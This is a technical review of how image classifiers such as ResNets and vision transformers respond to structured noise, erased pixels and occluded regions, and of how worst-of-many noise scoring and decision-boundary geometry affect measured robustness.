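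*Adversarially Robust Training through Structured Gradient Regularization* (Roth, Nowozin and colleagues, 2018) found a similar dependence on training, using noise whose correlation fades gradually with distance. Two pixels $r$ apart had a correlation of $e^{-r/\zeta}$, where the length $\zeta$ ranged from 1 to 16 pixels and the noise strength was fixed. The study trained two CIFAR-10 networks with different penalties on the slope of the loss. The first penalty treated all pixels separately, and the second took into account how neighbouring pixels vary together in adversarial perturbations. At a correlation length of about 16 pixels, the second network's accuracy was over 25% higher, even when each picture was scored on the worst of 100 draws. The two networks' accuracies converged as the length shrank, so robustness to fine noise is a poor guide to robustness to coarse noise.

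### Perlin and Gabor noise

*Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González, 2018) tests two patterns that programmers use to draw textures in computer graphics.

Perlin noise starts from a grid with cells $\lambda$ pixels wide. Each grid corner gets a random direction, and brightness rises in that direction like a ramp. Blending the ramps from the four nearest corners gives soft hills and hollows. Co and colleagues added up to four such layers, each twice as fine as the one before, and passed the sum $S$ through a sine function:

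$$G(x,y) = \sin\big(2\pi\phi\, S(x,y)\big)$$

The sine turns the hills into bands that look like contour lines on a map. A higher sine frequency $\phi$ makes the bands thinner.

Gabor noise scatters copies of a small striped patch over the picture at random and adds them up. At a point $r$ pixels from its centre, the patch has the value

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi u}{\lambda}\right) e^{-\pi\sigma^2 r^2}$$

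Here $u$ is the point's distance from the centre, measured at right angles to the stripes, $\lambda$ is the distance from one stripe to the next, and $\sigma$ controls how quickly the patch fades out. The stripes can run in any direction. Co and colleagues then evened out the contrast across the picture.

They drew 1,000 patterns of each kind with random settings and added each one to 5,000 ImageNet pictures. No colour value could change by more than 16 on the 0-to-255 scale, or 0.063 on the 0-to-1 scale. For comparison, they used random sign noise, which raises or lowers every colour value independently by exactly 16. Inception v3, a convolutional network, misclassified:

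- 22.3% of clean pictures
- 27.0% with the median random sign pattern
- 49.1% with the median Gabor pattern
- 57.7% with the median Perlin pattern

The L-infinity limit favours sign noise. Sign noise changes every pixel by the full limit, so its RMS change is 0.063, the largest the limit allows. A sine wave that just reaches the limit has an RMS change of only 0.044 and half the energy of sign noise. The median Perlin pattern nevertheless added 35.4 points of error, compared with 4.7 for sign noise.

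Colour could explain a small part of this gap. The formulas for Perlin and Gabor noise give one value per pixel, so the three colours presumably change together, while sign noise changes them separately. By the earlier calculation, changing them together could triple the variance in a filter's output. With half the energy, the net increase would be at most a factor of 1.5, far too little to explain a sevenfold difference in added errors.

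Structured noise did not always do more damage, though. The weakest Gabor pattern caused fewer errors than any of the sign patterns. Co and colleagues therefore looked for the settings that affected the error rate. For Gabor noise, only the wavelength $\lambda$ had a strong effect. Its correlation with the error rate was at least 0.52 on all five networks they tested, so broader stripes caused more errors. For Perlin noise, the wavelength of the grid had little effect (a correlation of at most 0.25), but the sine frequency had a moderately strong positive correlation with the error rate on the four networks without adversarial training, so thinner bands caused more errors on those networks.

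Damage may peak at an intermediate pattern size. This would explain why thinner Perlin bands did no less damage than thicker ones, and why broader Gabor stripes did no less than narrower ones. A consistent rise or fall in damage with pattern size would not explain both results. A linear correlation can't be used to detect such a peak, and its sign depends on whether most of the patterns tested are finer or coarser than the worst size.

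The settings also don't reliably indicate the actual size of the patterns. In *On Procedural Adversarial Noise Attack And Defense*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2021) repeated both attacks with Gabor patches 23 pixels wide. A patch that narrow can't fit stripes 100 pixels apart, so a long wavelength produces a plain blob. If Co and colleagues used patches of similar width, their correlation mostly shows that blobs up to about 20 pixels wide did more harm than fine stripes.

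Where the hills are steepest, the spacing of Perlin bands is roughly $\lambda/\phi$, where $\lambda$ is the grid size and $\phi$ is the sine frequency. Yan and colleagues used a grid of 60 pixels and a sine frequency of 36, which puts the bands only a few pixels apart, although each band can run across much of the picture. The pattern is fine across the bands and coarse along them, so a single number can't describe its size.

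### Differences between datasets

The worst size also depends on what the network has learned to recognize. In *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness*, Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues (2021) made heat maps for CIFAR-10 and for SVHN (Street View House Numbers), a set of photographed digits. Both datasets have 32-pixel pictures, and the waves had a strength of 4 in both cases. The CIFAR-10 network was sensitive to both low and high frequencies, while the SVHN network was sensitive only to low ones.

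Bernhard and colleagues used a different architecture for each dataset, which could have caused the difference. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, avoided this problem by training a ResNet-50 on each dataset. They calculated the slope of the loss with respect to every pixel, split these slopes into waves, and measured the share of the energy at each frequency. The CIFAR-10 network was most sensitive to high frequencies and the SVHN network to low ones. ImageNet networks were sensitive to a wide range of frequencies, and most sensitive to those in the middle.

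This measure exaggerates the importance of high frequencies because it adds up all the waves at the same distance from the centre of the frequency map, and there are more waves farther out. A network equally sensitive to every wave would appear most sensitive to fairly high frequencies. This bias can't explain the contrast between CIFAR-10 and SVHN, because their pictures have the same number of pixels. Krishnamachari and colleagues found the same contrast when they added single waves to the pictures. The CIFAR-10 network made the most errors at medium to high frequencies, and the SVHN network at low to medium ones.

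CIFAR-10 and ImageNet may differ less than these descriptions suggest. The finest horizontal or vertical wave that a 32-pixel-wide CIFAR-10 image can hold has 16 cycles. On a 224-pixel-wide ImageNet image, each cycle of a 16-cycle wave is 14 pixels long, which is fairly coarse. If a pattern's size relative to the object matters more than its size in pixels, high frequencies on CIFAR-10 correspond to low or middle frequencies on ImageNet.

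Yan and colleagues found another difference between the two datasets when they tested two kinds of noise with an L-infinity limit of 0.0465. Simplex noise is a variant of Perlin noise, while Worley noise scatters points over the picture and shades each pixel by its distance from the nearest point. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 misclassified 61.6% of pictures with Worley noise made from 100 points, and 54.3% with the most damaging kind of simplex noise. On CIFAR-10, simplex noise did more damage, at 39.0% compared with 37.0% for Worley noise.

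Worley noise with more points has smaller cells. On CIFAR-10, raising the number of points from 50 to 100 shrinks the cells from about 4.5 to 3.2 pixels, and it increased error rates by about 3 percentage points on all four networks that Yan and colleagues tested. This is consistent with CIFAR-10 networks being more sensitive to fine patterns. On 224-pixel pictures, the same change shrinks the cells from about 32 to 22 pixels, and its effect on error rates ranged from a fall of 1 percentage point to a rise of 4. Effects this small could easily come from the particular patterns drawn.

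The most damaging pattern size also depends on the network's architecture. Krishnamachari and colleagues found that Inception v3 was relatively sensitive to low frequencies and a vision transformer to middle and high ones, while several other convolutional networks became less sensitive at high frequencies. All the networks in this section are designs from 2021 or earlier, so the worst size could be different for the much larger vision models that followed.

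### Noise bands that affect people and networks

In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) compared 76 networks with 14 people using critical band masking, a method psychologists first developed to study hearing. The method adds noise from one narrow band of frequencies at a time and measures how much an observer can tolerate.

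Subramanian and colleagues used greyscale ImageNet photographs from 16 broad categories, such as "bear" and "bicycle". They reduced the contrast to 20% so that strong noise would not push pixels outside the brightness range. They then added Gaussian noise from one of seven bands, each an octave wide, so that its highest frequency was twice its lowest. The band centres ranged from 1.75 to 112 cycles across the picture. Every band was tested at the same noise strengths, with standard deviations from 0.02 to 0.16. Because of the low contrast, noise of 0.04 was as strong relative to the picture as noise of 0.2 would be on an ordinary photograph.

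For each band, Subramanian and colleagues found the noise level at which accuracy fell to 50%. They fitted a bell curve to the seven results and measured its width at half its height. The width shows how large a range of frequencies interferes with recognition.

People were most sensitive to noise in a band one octave wide, roughly 28 to 56 cycles per picture (waves 4 to 8 pixels long), and could still recognize objects through much coarser or finer noise. The networks were sensitive to wider bands, from 2.3 octaves (a fivefold range of frequencies) for ViT-B, a vision transformer, to 6 octaves (a 63-fold range, almost everything in the test) for an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

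Each combination of band and noise level had only about 30 pictures, so the individual thresholds are rough. For one network at 50% accuracy, 30 pictures give a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way. But all 76 networks, including several trained on far more pictures than ImageNet contains, had wider curves than people did, so the result is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Coarse noise interferes with a network's recognition at strengths that leave human recognition intact, which helps explain why the errors it causes can seem so strange to people. But very fine noise does this too, so the comparison with humans gives no reason to think that coarse noise is a special weakness of networks.

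### Similarity to early filters

Co and colleagues suggest that Perlin and Gabor noise exploit the simple features that a network's first layers detect. Many of the filters in those layers resemble Gabor patches or blobs of colour, so a picture covered in stripes or blobs should activate many of them at once.

Some of their results fit this explanation. A pattern that caused many errors on one network usually did so on the others, with correlations of at least 0.80. This is expected because networks trained on the same photographs tend to learn similar early filters. The patterns also resemble perturbations that Khrulkov and Oseledets had calculated to disturb a chosen layer of a network. Those perturbations worked better when that layer was an early one.

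But Gabor noise matches the filters most closely, and Perlin noise did more harm. Co and colleagues propose that Perlin noise is a more complex mixture of simple features. That is possible, but the explanation could fit either result, so this one doesn't strongly support it. The effect of wavelength is also hard to explain this way, because a 7-by-7 filter has no room for stripes much more than 7 pixels apart, yet Gabor noise did more harm as its wavelength increased. Similarity to the filters explains more convincingly why structured patterns disturb many networks than which size disturbs them most.

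### Reliance on texture

Another explanation is that networks recognize objects largely by texture, such as fur or bark, which noise of the right size can disrupt. Researchers measure this reliance with pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, for example a cat with an elephant's skin. People classify 99% of these pictures by shape, while most of the networks that Subramanian and colleagues tested classified only 10% to 20% that way.

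Noise could mislead a classifier by adding a false texture. One Gabor pattern did have this effect on Inception v3, which labelled 37.8% of the pictures it got wrong as "window screen". Another pattern caused almost as many errors, but its most common wrong label, "quilt", accounted for only 6.0% of them. For about 90% of the Gabor patterns that Co and colleagues tested, the most common wrong label applied to at most 9% of pictures. False textures therefore explain only a minority of the errors. The errors were usually scattered over many categories, as they would be if the noise hid the real texture.

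Making a network rely less on texture is one way to test the explanation. Stylized-ImageNet does this by repainting the training photographs in the styles of various paintings, which keeps the shapes but changes the textures. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) tested a ResNet-50 trained partly on these pictures and another trained with AugMix. The figures are error rates on ImageNet.

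| Noise | Normal training | Stylized-ImageNet | AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentric sine waves | 84.7% | 79.6% | 76.3% |
| Single-frequency waves | 79.0% | 69.2% | 67.4% |
| Blue noise | 68.6% | 54.7% | 43.2% |
| Brown noise | 37.5% | 37.8% | 38.8% |
| Perlin noise | 34.3% | 35.3% | 32.4% |

Blue noise here consists of scattered dark pixels and has most of its energy at high frequencies. Brown noise has most of its energy at low frequencies, and ordinary Perlin noise, without the sine bands, is also smooth. The rows are not comparable, because Mintun and colleagues chose the severities to give the whole benchmark about the same average error as ImageNet-C, not to make the noises equally strong. The first column therefore doesn't show that smooth noise is the least harmful.

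Comparisons within a row are fair. Training on Stylized-ImageNet reduced errors by 5 to 14 points on the waves and the blue noise, but did not help against the two smooth noises. Mintun and colleagues suggest that it works mostly against higher frequencies because it mainly varies texture. If they are right, reliance on texture is a reasonable explanation for the harm done by fine and medium patterns, but a poor one for the harm done by broad blotches.

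The evidence is weaker than it looks even for the finer patterns. AugMix, which is not designed to replace textures, reduced errors on the same three noises by even more than Stylized-ImageNet did. That smaller improvement may come from more varied training pictures in general. Subramanian and colleagues found that networks with narrower frequency bands relied more on shape, but band width explained only 29% of the variation between networks, and a correlation does not show which causes which.

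A broader explanation, which fits more of the results, is that noise does the most harm at the sizes of the details a network has learned to use, whether or not they are textures. SVHN networks classify house numbers, which consist of a few broad strokes, and they are sensitive to broad waves. CIFAR-10 networks depend on fine detail. When Krishnamachari and colleagues removed all waves with more than 7 cycles across the picture, a ResNet-50's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.9% to 24.9%.

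Bernhard and colleagues came closest to a direct test. They trained several networks on CIFAR-10 images with the high frequencies removed, so the networks could not learn to use fine detail. The more fine detail they removed, the less sensitive the networks became to high-frequency noise.

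## Erased pixels and erased regions

Salt-and-pepper noise and dropout replace pixel values instead of adding to them. This can harm a classifier both by removing true content, such as a bird's beak, and by adding false content, such as a black square with sharp edges.

Under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, a mid-grey pixel stays within 0.2 of its original value 95% of the time. Salt-and-pepper noise with the same RMS change replaces 4% of mid-grey pixels and leaves the other 96% unchanged. How much information salt-and-pepper noise destroys depends on how well the unchanged pixels predict the original values of the replaced ones.

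### Scattered holes and large holes

Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, so the average of the surviving neighbours is a fair guess at a missing pixel. Suppose that noise drops half of all pixels independently. The chance that all eight neighbours of a missing pixel are missing too is

$$0.5^8 = \tfrac{1}{256} \approx 0.4\%$$

A 224-by-224 picture then has about 25,000 missing pixels, of which only about 100 have no surviving neighbour.

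If half the pixels are removed in random blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, 88% of the missing pixels have no surviving neighbour. An eye 10 pixels across covers about 80 pixels. Removing half the pixels independently leaves about 40 of them, spread over the whole eye, while a single block can remove them all.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *JEPA Learns What the Mask Leaves Unrecoverable*, measured how well simple methods can fill such holes. They hid 16-pixel patches of 5,000 ImageNet pictures in eight arrangements of equal area, then filled them in with three methods that assume only that pictures are mostly smooth. With the simplest method, the typical error per value was roughly 0.12 for scattered patches and 0.19 for one large block. Long strips one patch tall were as easy to fill as scattered patches, although they were connected and covered as much area as the block. The difficulty therefore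 depends on the depth of a hole, meaning how far its interior is from the nearest visible pixel. Single missing pixels, which Xie and Alanwar did not test, should be easier still.

Classifiers often show the opposite pattern. The ResNet-50 that Malik and colleagues tested lost more accuracy when 10% of the pixels were erased individually than when they were erased in 16-pixel patches. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* reports that models generally did worse when half of each picture was erased as single pixels than when it was erased as patches.

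Newer models also lose more accuracy to small, scattered erasures than to large ones. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP models, which classify a picture by matching it to written category names. They used pictures of 18 kinds of vehicle and covered from 0% to 100% of each picture with mid-grey. Averaged over all levels of coverage, the accuracy of one large transformer was about 60% of its original value under dots 1 to 3 pixels wide, 62% under thin streaks, 79% when a single grey region advanced from one side, and 81% under six vertical bars. At 80% coverage, the bars lowered its accuracy by 21.6 points and the streaks by 60.2.

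The test set had only about 30 pictures per vehicle, but a gap of nearly 40 points is too large to attribute to the small sample. If lost information were the main cause of the errors, deep holes should have done more harm than shallow ones.

### When the label is beyond recovery

Some errors are unavoidable. If a block covers the whole bird, no classifier can name the species except by guessing from the background. For a noisy picture $x'$, the highest accuracy that any classifier could reach is

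$$A^* = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_y P(y \mid x')\right]$$

where $P(y \mid x')$ is the probability that category $y$ is correct given everything visible in $x'$. Errors that bring a network's accuracy below $A^*$ reveal brittleness, and the remaining errors are due to missing information.

Nobody can calculate $A^*$ for photographs, but if any observer scores 80% on the noisy pictures, $A^*$ must be at least 80%. A low score doesn't set an upper limit on $A^*$, because a better observer might still succeed. Tests on people and on specially trained networks can therefore show that a classifier is brittle, but not that a label is impossible to recover.

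Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition*, use human accuracy as this kind of yardstick. They compared 20 people with networks at recognizing objects partly hidden behind other things in real videos. Overall, vision transformers did only modestly worse than people. But when the object was visible only through small gaps, such as those in a fence or between leaves, accuracy fell much further for networks than for people, especially for convolutional networks. Many small pieces of the object remain visible in these cases, so much of the networks' loss of accuracy was avoidable.

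Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Dropping Pixels for Adversarial Robustness*, trained networks to classify pictures with most of their values missing. They dropped each colour value independently and replaced it with mid-grey. At a drop rate of 90%, a CIFAR-10 picture keeps only about 307 of its 3,072 values. The results for a 110-layer ResNet were:

| Training pictures | Test pictures | Accuracy |
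|---|---|---|
| intact | intact | 93.9% |
| 90% of values dropped | 90% dropped | 81.1% |
| random drop rates from 0% to 100% | 90% dropped | 83.0% |

So at least 83% of the pictures were still recognizable from a tenth of their values. On German traffic signs, the loss at this drop rate was only about 4 points. The ResNet-50 tested by Malik and colleagues, which had no such training, lost 42 points when 10% of the pixels were missing. That test used ImageNet, whose 1,000 categories may require finer detail, so the comparison is only suggestive. Hosseini and colleagues expect larger pictures to tolerate even higher drop rates but did not test this.

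Training only at the 90% drop rate also changed what the network's first layer computed. Its filters had large weights only at their centres, so they passed on individual pixels instead of comparing neighbours. This makes sense because at that rate the holes produce most differences between adjacent values. Hosseini and colleagues also trained a network to classify sparse pictures while giving every category an equal score on intact ones. It still reached 78.9% accuracy on the sparse ones, so a network can evidently recognize sparse pictures without learning to recognize normal ones.

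Large blocks eventually do remove the label. Suppose an object fills the central quarter of a picture, and the noise removes three quarters of the picture. If it removes 12 cells of a 4-by-4 grid, the chance that all four cells containing the object disappear is

$$\binom{12}{8} \Big/ \binom{16}{12} = \frac{495}{1820} \approx 27\%$$

With 16-pixel patches, the object covers 49, and the chance of losing all 49 is less than one in a million. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* reports that transformers' advantage over convolutional networks shrank considerably when the missing blocks came from a 4-by-4 grid and covered much of the picture. According to the paper, this is because such blocks probably remove every useful cue, which no architecture can make up for.

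At the other extreme, *FENCEBOX* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2020) applied very light coarse dropout, erasing at most eight boxes of up to 8 by 8 pixels from a 299-by-299 picture, or at most 0.6% of its area. A network still misclassified 6 of 100 pictures that it had classified correctly without the boxes. Some of those six may have been borderline cases, but such small boxes are unlikely to have hidden the object in many of them.

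### Black squares as false features

A black square on a mid-grey background has a brightness step of 0.5 on every side, as strong as many real outlines. For the same erased area, smaller holes create more of these borders. At a density of 10%, each missing pixel has on average 3.6 sides facing a surviving pixel if pixels are erased singly, 0.9 if they are erased in 4×4 blocks and 0.2 in 16×16 blocks. This may be why scattered holes do so much harm, but border length can't be the whole explanation, because the ResNet-50 that Malik and colleagues tested did worse with 4×4 blocks than with single pixels.

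The wrong answers are better evidence that networks treat erased regions as part of the picture. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) blacked out 16-pixel patches of ImageNet pictures and recorded which categories a ResNet-50 chose. With half the patches gone, its answers were concentrated in a few categories unrelated to the pictures, among them "crossword puzzle", "maze" and "carton". "Crossword puzzle" is a reasonable label for a grid of black squares, even if the original picture shows something else, such as a flatworm.

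Jain and colleagues call this missingness bias, because the network responds to the "missing" areas instead of ignoring them. They found that:

- The ResNet often changed its answer even when the least relevant patches disappeared first.
- Once a quarter of the picture was missing, its new answers had largely lost any connection to the original ones.
- Filling the patches with an average colour or random colours caused similar bias, so black is not essential.
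- Blurring the patches caused less bias, as did using very large patches.

In another test, the researchers blacked out only the people in photographs and checked whether each network still detected the other objects. The ResNet changed its answers about those objects more than a transformer did, although the objects were still visible. Lost context could explain part of this, since a person is a clue that a tie is present, but both models lost that clue.

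Retraining the ResNet on pictures with half the patches blacked out made its predictions much more stable when patches were missing. The remaining patches evidently contained information that the normally trained network did not use.

### Why transformers cope better with missing patches

A vision transformer processes a picture as a list of patches, so Jain and colleagues could delete patches from the list instead of painting them black. With deletion, a small transformer showed almost no bias towards particular categories. Deletion isn't the only source of its advantage, because the transformer also did much better than the ResNet when both models were given blacked-out patches, though not as well as with deletion.

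*Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* used blackened patches throughout. DeiT-B, a larger relative of DeiT-S, still classified 37% of ImageNet pictures correctly with 90% of their patches black. The paper also describes a test that covers no part of the object but shrinks each picture to 128 by 128 pixels and places it in a corner of a black 224-by-224 canvas. DeiT-S classified 62.9% of these pictures correctly, and a ResNet-50 only 5.4%. Shrinking removes some detail, but the transformer's score shows that most of the pictures were still recognizable.

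Another of the paper's experiments suggests that the ResNet-50's errors arise early in the network. Setting a random quarter of the values to zero at the entrance to its first main group of layers reduced accuracy to 0.14%. Doing the same just before the final averaging step left accuracy at 75.7%, and zeroing three quarters of the values there left it at 73.6%. Zeros at the last step mostly shrink the average, while zeros near the start pass through many more filters, which can turn them into false features.

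Training could also explain part of the difference between the models. The DeiT models learned from heavily altered pictures, which may have prepared them for missing areas. Jain and colleagues used only cropping and flipping as augmentation for both of their models and still found a large gap. *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025) describes another comparison, between DeiT-S and a ResNet-50 with matched training. The transformer was no longer better against adversarial attacks, but it was still better on unfamiliar kinds of pictures, including those in ImageNet-C. So architecture probably accounts for some of the tolerance to missing patches.

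*OASIC* (2026) calls that tolerance "largely incidental", because transformers still lose accuracy when something hides much of the object or hides it in a structured pattern. In the vehicle study by van Woerden and colleagues, a transformer's advantage over a convolutional network was largest where many small pieces of the picture survived. The two had the same accuracy on uncovered pictures. Under small dots, the transformer kept 60% of that accuracy and the convolutional network kept 38%, but under the single advancing region they kept 75% and 72%.

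### Changing only the colour of the hole

To separate the effects of false content from those of lost content, an experiment can hide the same pixels every time and change only what replaces them. In *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026) did this with 80 ImageNet pictures, covering each object with identical horizontal bars in black, a colour from the object or a colour from the surrounding scene.

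The 165 human participants saw a picture for 150 milliseconds, with or without bars over it, and then judged whether a second, uncovered picture showed the same kind of object. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Participants were right 93.0% of the time without bars, 87.4% with black bars, 87.1% with object-coloured bars and 85.5% with scene-coloured bars. They did slightly worse when the bars blended into the scene than with the other bars.

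Older convolutional networks, including ResNet, showed the opposite pattern. They did worst with black bars and best with scene-coloured ones, whether the bars were horizontal, vertical or diagonal. The bars hid the same pixels whatever their colour, so the extra errors with black bars must come from the false content. Two of the three transformers did worst with scene-coloured bars, as people did, but the differences were small, and 80 pictures are too few to measure them well.

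A second experiment by King and colleagues used a much larger test set, the 10,000 validation pictures of Tiny ImageNet. Adding one coloured square, covering at most a sixteenth of the picture, lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.6%. Training with black squares raised accuracy on the altered pictures only to 62.3%, while training with coloured squares raised it to 65.7%. The square had evidently hidden almost nothing needed to classify the picture, so nearly all of the first network's drop in accuracy was avoidable.

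False content can mislead transformers too. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a transformer correctly labels "tumor". Blacking out irrelevant parts of the scan changes the answer to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible.

They corrected such errors without retraining the network, by applying a learned linear formula to its final category scores:

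$$z' = Wz + b$$

Here $z$ is the list of scores, and $W$ and $b$ are weights fitted on pairs of intact and partly blackened inputs. The correction improved accuracy at every level of removal, so the original scores must still have contained usable information about the right answer. Sridhar and colleagues conclude that the bias is often superficial. This conclusion may not carry over to ImageNet. They tested medical tasks, and with ImageNet's 1,000 categories, $W$ alone would have a million weights to fit.

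## Picking the worst of many noise samples

The 2021 study scored every picture on the worst of 50 noise samples, so its ranking reflects both how much damage a typical sample does and how much the samples differ from one another.

### One draw, the worst of several, and an optimized change

Random noise is not adversarial in the strict sense, because nobody chooses it to cause an error. Drawing several samples and keeping the most damaging one is a simple form of search, and its result is weakly adversarial. Let $q_j$ be the probability that one noise sample makes the network misclassify picture $j$. If each of $n$ pictures gets $k$ independent samples, the expected worst-of-k accuracy is

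$$A_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(1-q_j)^k$$

Setting $k = 1$ gives single-draw accuracy. If $q_j$ is 0.1 for every picture, single-draw accuracy is 90%, but worst-of-50 accuracy is only $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. A near-zero worst-of-50 score therefore doesn't mean that a typical noise sample greatly reduces accuracy. If noise instead always fooled the network on a tenth of the pictures and never on the rest, single-draw and worst-of-50 accuracy would both be 90%.

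The lowest score in the 2021 study was a worst-of-50 accuracy of 0.1%. The network classified 68.4% of the pictures correctly when they were clean. If coarse noise had fooled it 12% of the time on each of those pictures, its worst-of-50 accuracy would have been about 0.1%, but its accuracy with one noise sample per picture would have been 60%.

In practice, errors tend to concentrate on certain pictures. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* reports that a ResNet-50 classified 76.0% of ImageNet pictures correctly when they were intact, 63.4% after one random rotation and shift, and 47.8% after the worst of ten such changes. If all the pictures it got right when intact had been equally fragile, the worst of ten would have left accuracy at about 12%. Trying all 775 combinations of rotation and shift on a grid reduced accuracy to 31.4%. An optimizer that followed the slope of the loss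 for 200 steps reduced it only to 63.1%, about the same as a single random draw.

Optimization works far better when it can change every pixel separately. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured $1 - q_j$, which they call probabilistic robustness, for a normally trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Under uniform noise of up to 0.03, the network was still correct in 97.6% of random draws, averaged over the pictures it had classified correctly without noise. Its accuracy was zero under the strongest optimized attacks.

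Worst-of-50 accuracy would be much closer to the first figure. For 89.8% of the correctly classified pictures, at least 99% of the noise samples left the classifier's answer unchanged. Each of these pictures has at least a 60% chance ($0.99^{50}$) of staying correctly classified under all 50 samples, so worst-of-50 accuracy on the whole correctly classified group must be at least 54%.

*Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) draws the same distinction between random and worst-case changes. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a compromise in which a network must withstand most changes within a limit instead of all of them. Worst-of-50 scoring is a strict version of that compromise, since a picture with only a 1.4% chance of being misclassified on each noise sample still has about an even chance of failing.

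### Why blocks vary more from draw to draw

Suppose a classifier relies on a bird's head, which covers 32 by 32 pixels, and noise blackens each block of the picture independently with 10% probability. On average, the noise hides 10% of the head, whatever the block size. The variation around that average depends on how many blocks the head contains. The table assumes the blocks line up with the head.

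| Block width, in pixels | Blocks in the head | Standard deviation of the hidden share | Chance that one draw hides at least half | Chance that at least one of 50 draws does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 0.9 points | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 8 | 16 | 7.5 points | 0.006% | 0.3% |
| 16 | 4 | 15 points | 5.2% | 93% |
| 32 | 1 | 30 points | 10% | 99.5% |

With single pixels, the worst of 50 draws typically hides only about 12% of the head. With 32-pixel blocks, a tenth of the draws hide the whole head. A network that failed only when the whole head was hidden would therefore lose a tenth of its accuracy on a single draw and nearly all of its accuracy on the worst of 50.

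The default blocks in imgaug are about that size or larger, and they cover 6% of the picture on average. A feature that fits inside one block would disappear at least once in 50 draws on about 95% of pictures. If the 2021 study used these defaults, its scoring method alone could explain much of the damage from coarse dropout.

### The spread among fine and structured patterns

In their experiment with sign, Gabor and Perlin noise, Co and colleagues also measured how much individual patterns differ and what trying many of them achieves. The table shows error rates for Inception v3, which has an error rate of 22.3% on clean pictures.

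| | Sign noise | Gabor noise | Perlin noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of patterns | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Least damaging pattern | 26.0% | 24.7% | 26.4% |
| Middle half of the patterns | 26.8% to 27.1% | 39.9% to 53.3% | 47.2% to 63.7% |
| Most damaging pattern | 27.9% | 61.8% | 73.2% |
| Pictures misclassified at least once | 46.8% | 89.2% | 93.6% |

The sign patterns all had nearly the same effect, while the Perlin patterns ranged from almost harmless to very harmful. Even with ten times as many tries, sign noise fooled the network on half as many pictures as Perlin noise.

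The range for sign noise is narrow partly because differences between individual pictures mostly cancel when averaged over 5,000 of them. The last row better shows how much the samples differ on a single picture. By that measure, the share of pictures misclassified with sign noise rose from 27.0% with the median pattern to 46.8% with the worst pattern for each picture. Even so, sign noise barely affected more than 60% of the pictures on any of the five networks that Co and colleagues tested.

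Selection also explains only part of the gap between Perlin noise and sign noise. The median Perlin pattern caused 30.7 points more error than the median sign pattern, and the gap was 46.8 points with the worst pattern for each picture. About two thirds of the larger gap was therefore present in typical samples.

These figures don't isolate the effect of coarseness, because Co and colleagues drew new settings for every Perlin and Gabor pattern, whereas all the sign patterns had the same strength and fineness. On every network, wavelength alone accounted for at least 27% of the variation in error rate between Gabor patterns (the squared correlation). Patterns drawn at one fixed setting would presumably differ less.

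Structured noise also divided the pictures into two groups, one that it nearly always caused classifiers to get wrong and one that it rarely did. Gabor and Perlin noise affected largely the same pictures, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.92. Some pictures are evidently vulnerable to many noise patterns, so different samples often cause errors on the same pictures.

Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, found an even sharper division with fine noise. They tested 25 ImageNet photographs and 125 adversarial versions of them, adding 100 different noise samples to each picture. For nearly every picture, an early convolutional network called OverFeat either kept its answer on all 100 samples or changed it on all of them, so the worst of many samples is hardly worse than a single one. The division was less sharp for handwritten digits.

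Tabacof and Valle also tested noise with essentially the same variance as Gaussian noise but more extreme values, and it changed OverFeat's classifications more often. This is some evidence that large changes matter in themselves, although it comes from only a few photographs and one old network.

### How much larger random noise must be

If the classifier's decision boundary is a flat surface at a distance $D$ from the image, the shortest way to an error is straight towards it. A random direction in a space of $d$ dimensions is almost parallel to the boundary, and only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its length is perpendicular to it. A linear classifier can therefore withstand random noise about $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as the smallest adversarial change, a factor of 388 for an ImageNet picture.

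Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that this result extends from linear classifiers to networks with curved boundaries, provided the curvature is small enough. The curvature has to be small along the boundary between the correct category and each nearby rival, but not at the corners where several categories meet. Fawzi and colleagues could not measure the curvature directly in so many dimensions, but the boundaries of three networks looked nearly flat in two-dimensional slices.

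Taking the worst of several fine noise samples barely reduces the factor of 388. The component of the noise that points towards the boundary follows a bell curve, and the largest of 50 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. For 10,000 draws, it is 3.85. Under these assumptions, 50 tries reduce the necessary noise by a factor of a little more than two, while an optimizer reduces it by the full factor of 388.

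Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used the same geometry to estimate the distance to the nearest error from the error rate in noise. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ causes errors at a rate $\mu$, then

$$D = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $t$. An error rate of 1% at $\sigma = 0.1$ puts the nearest error at a distance of 0.23. A typical noise sample on a CIFAR-10 picture has an L2 size of 5.54, more than 20 times as large.

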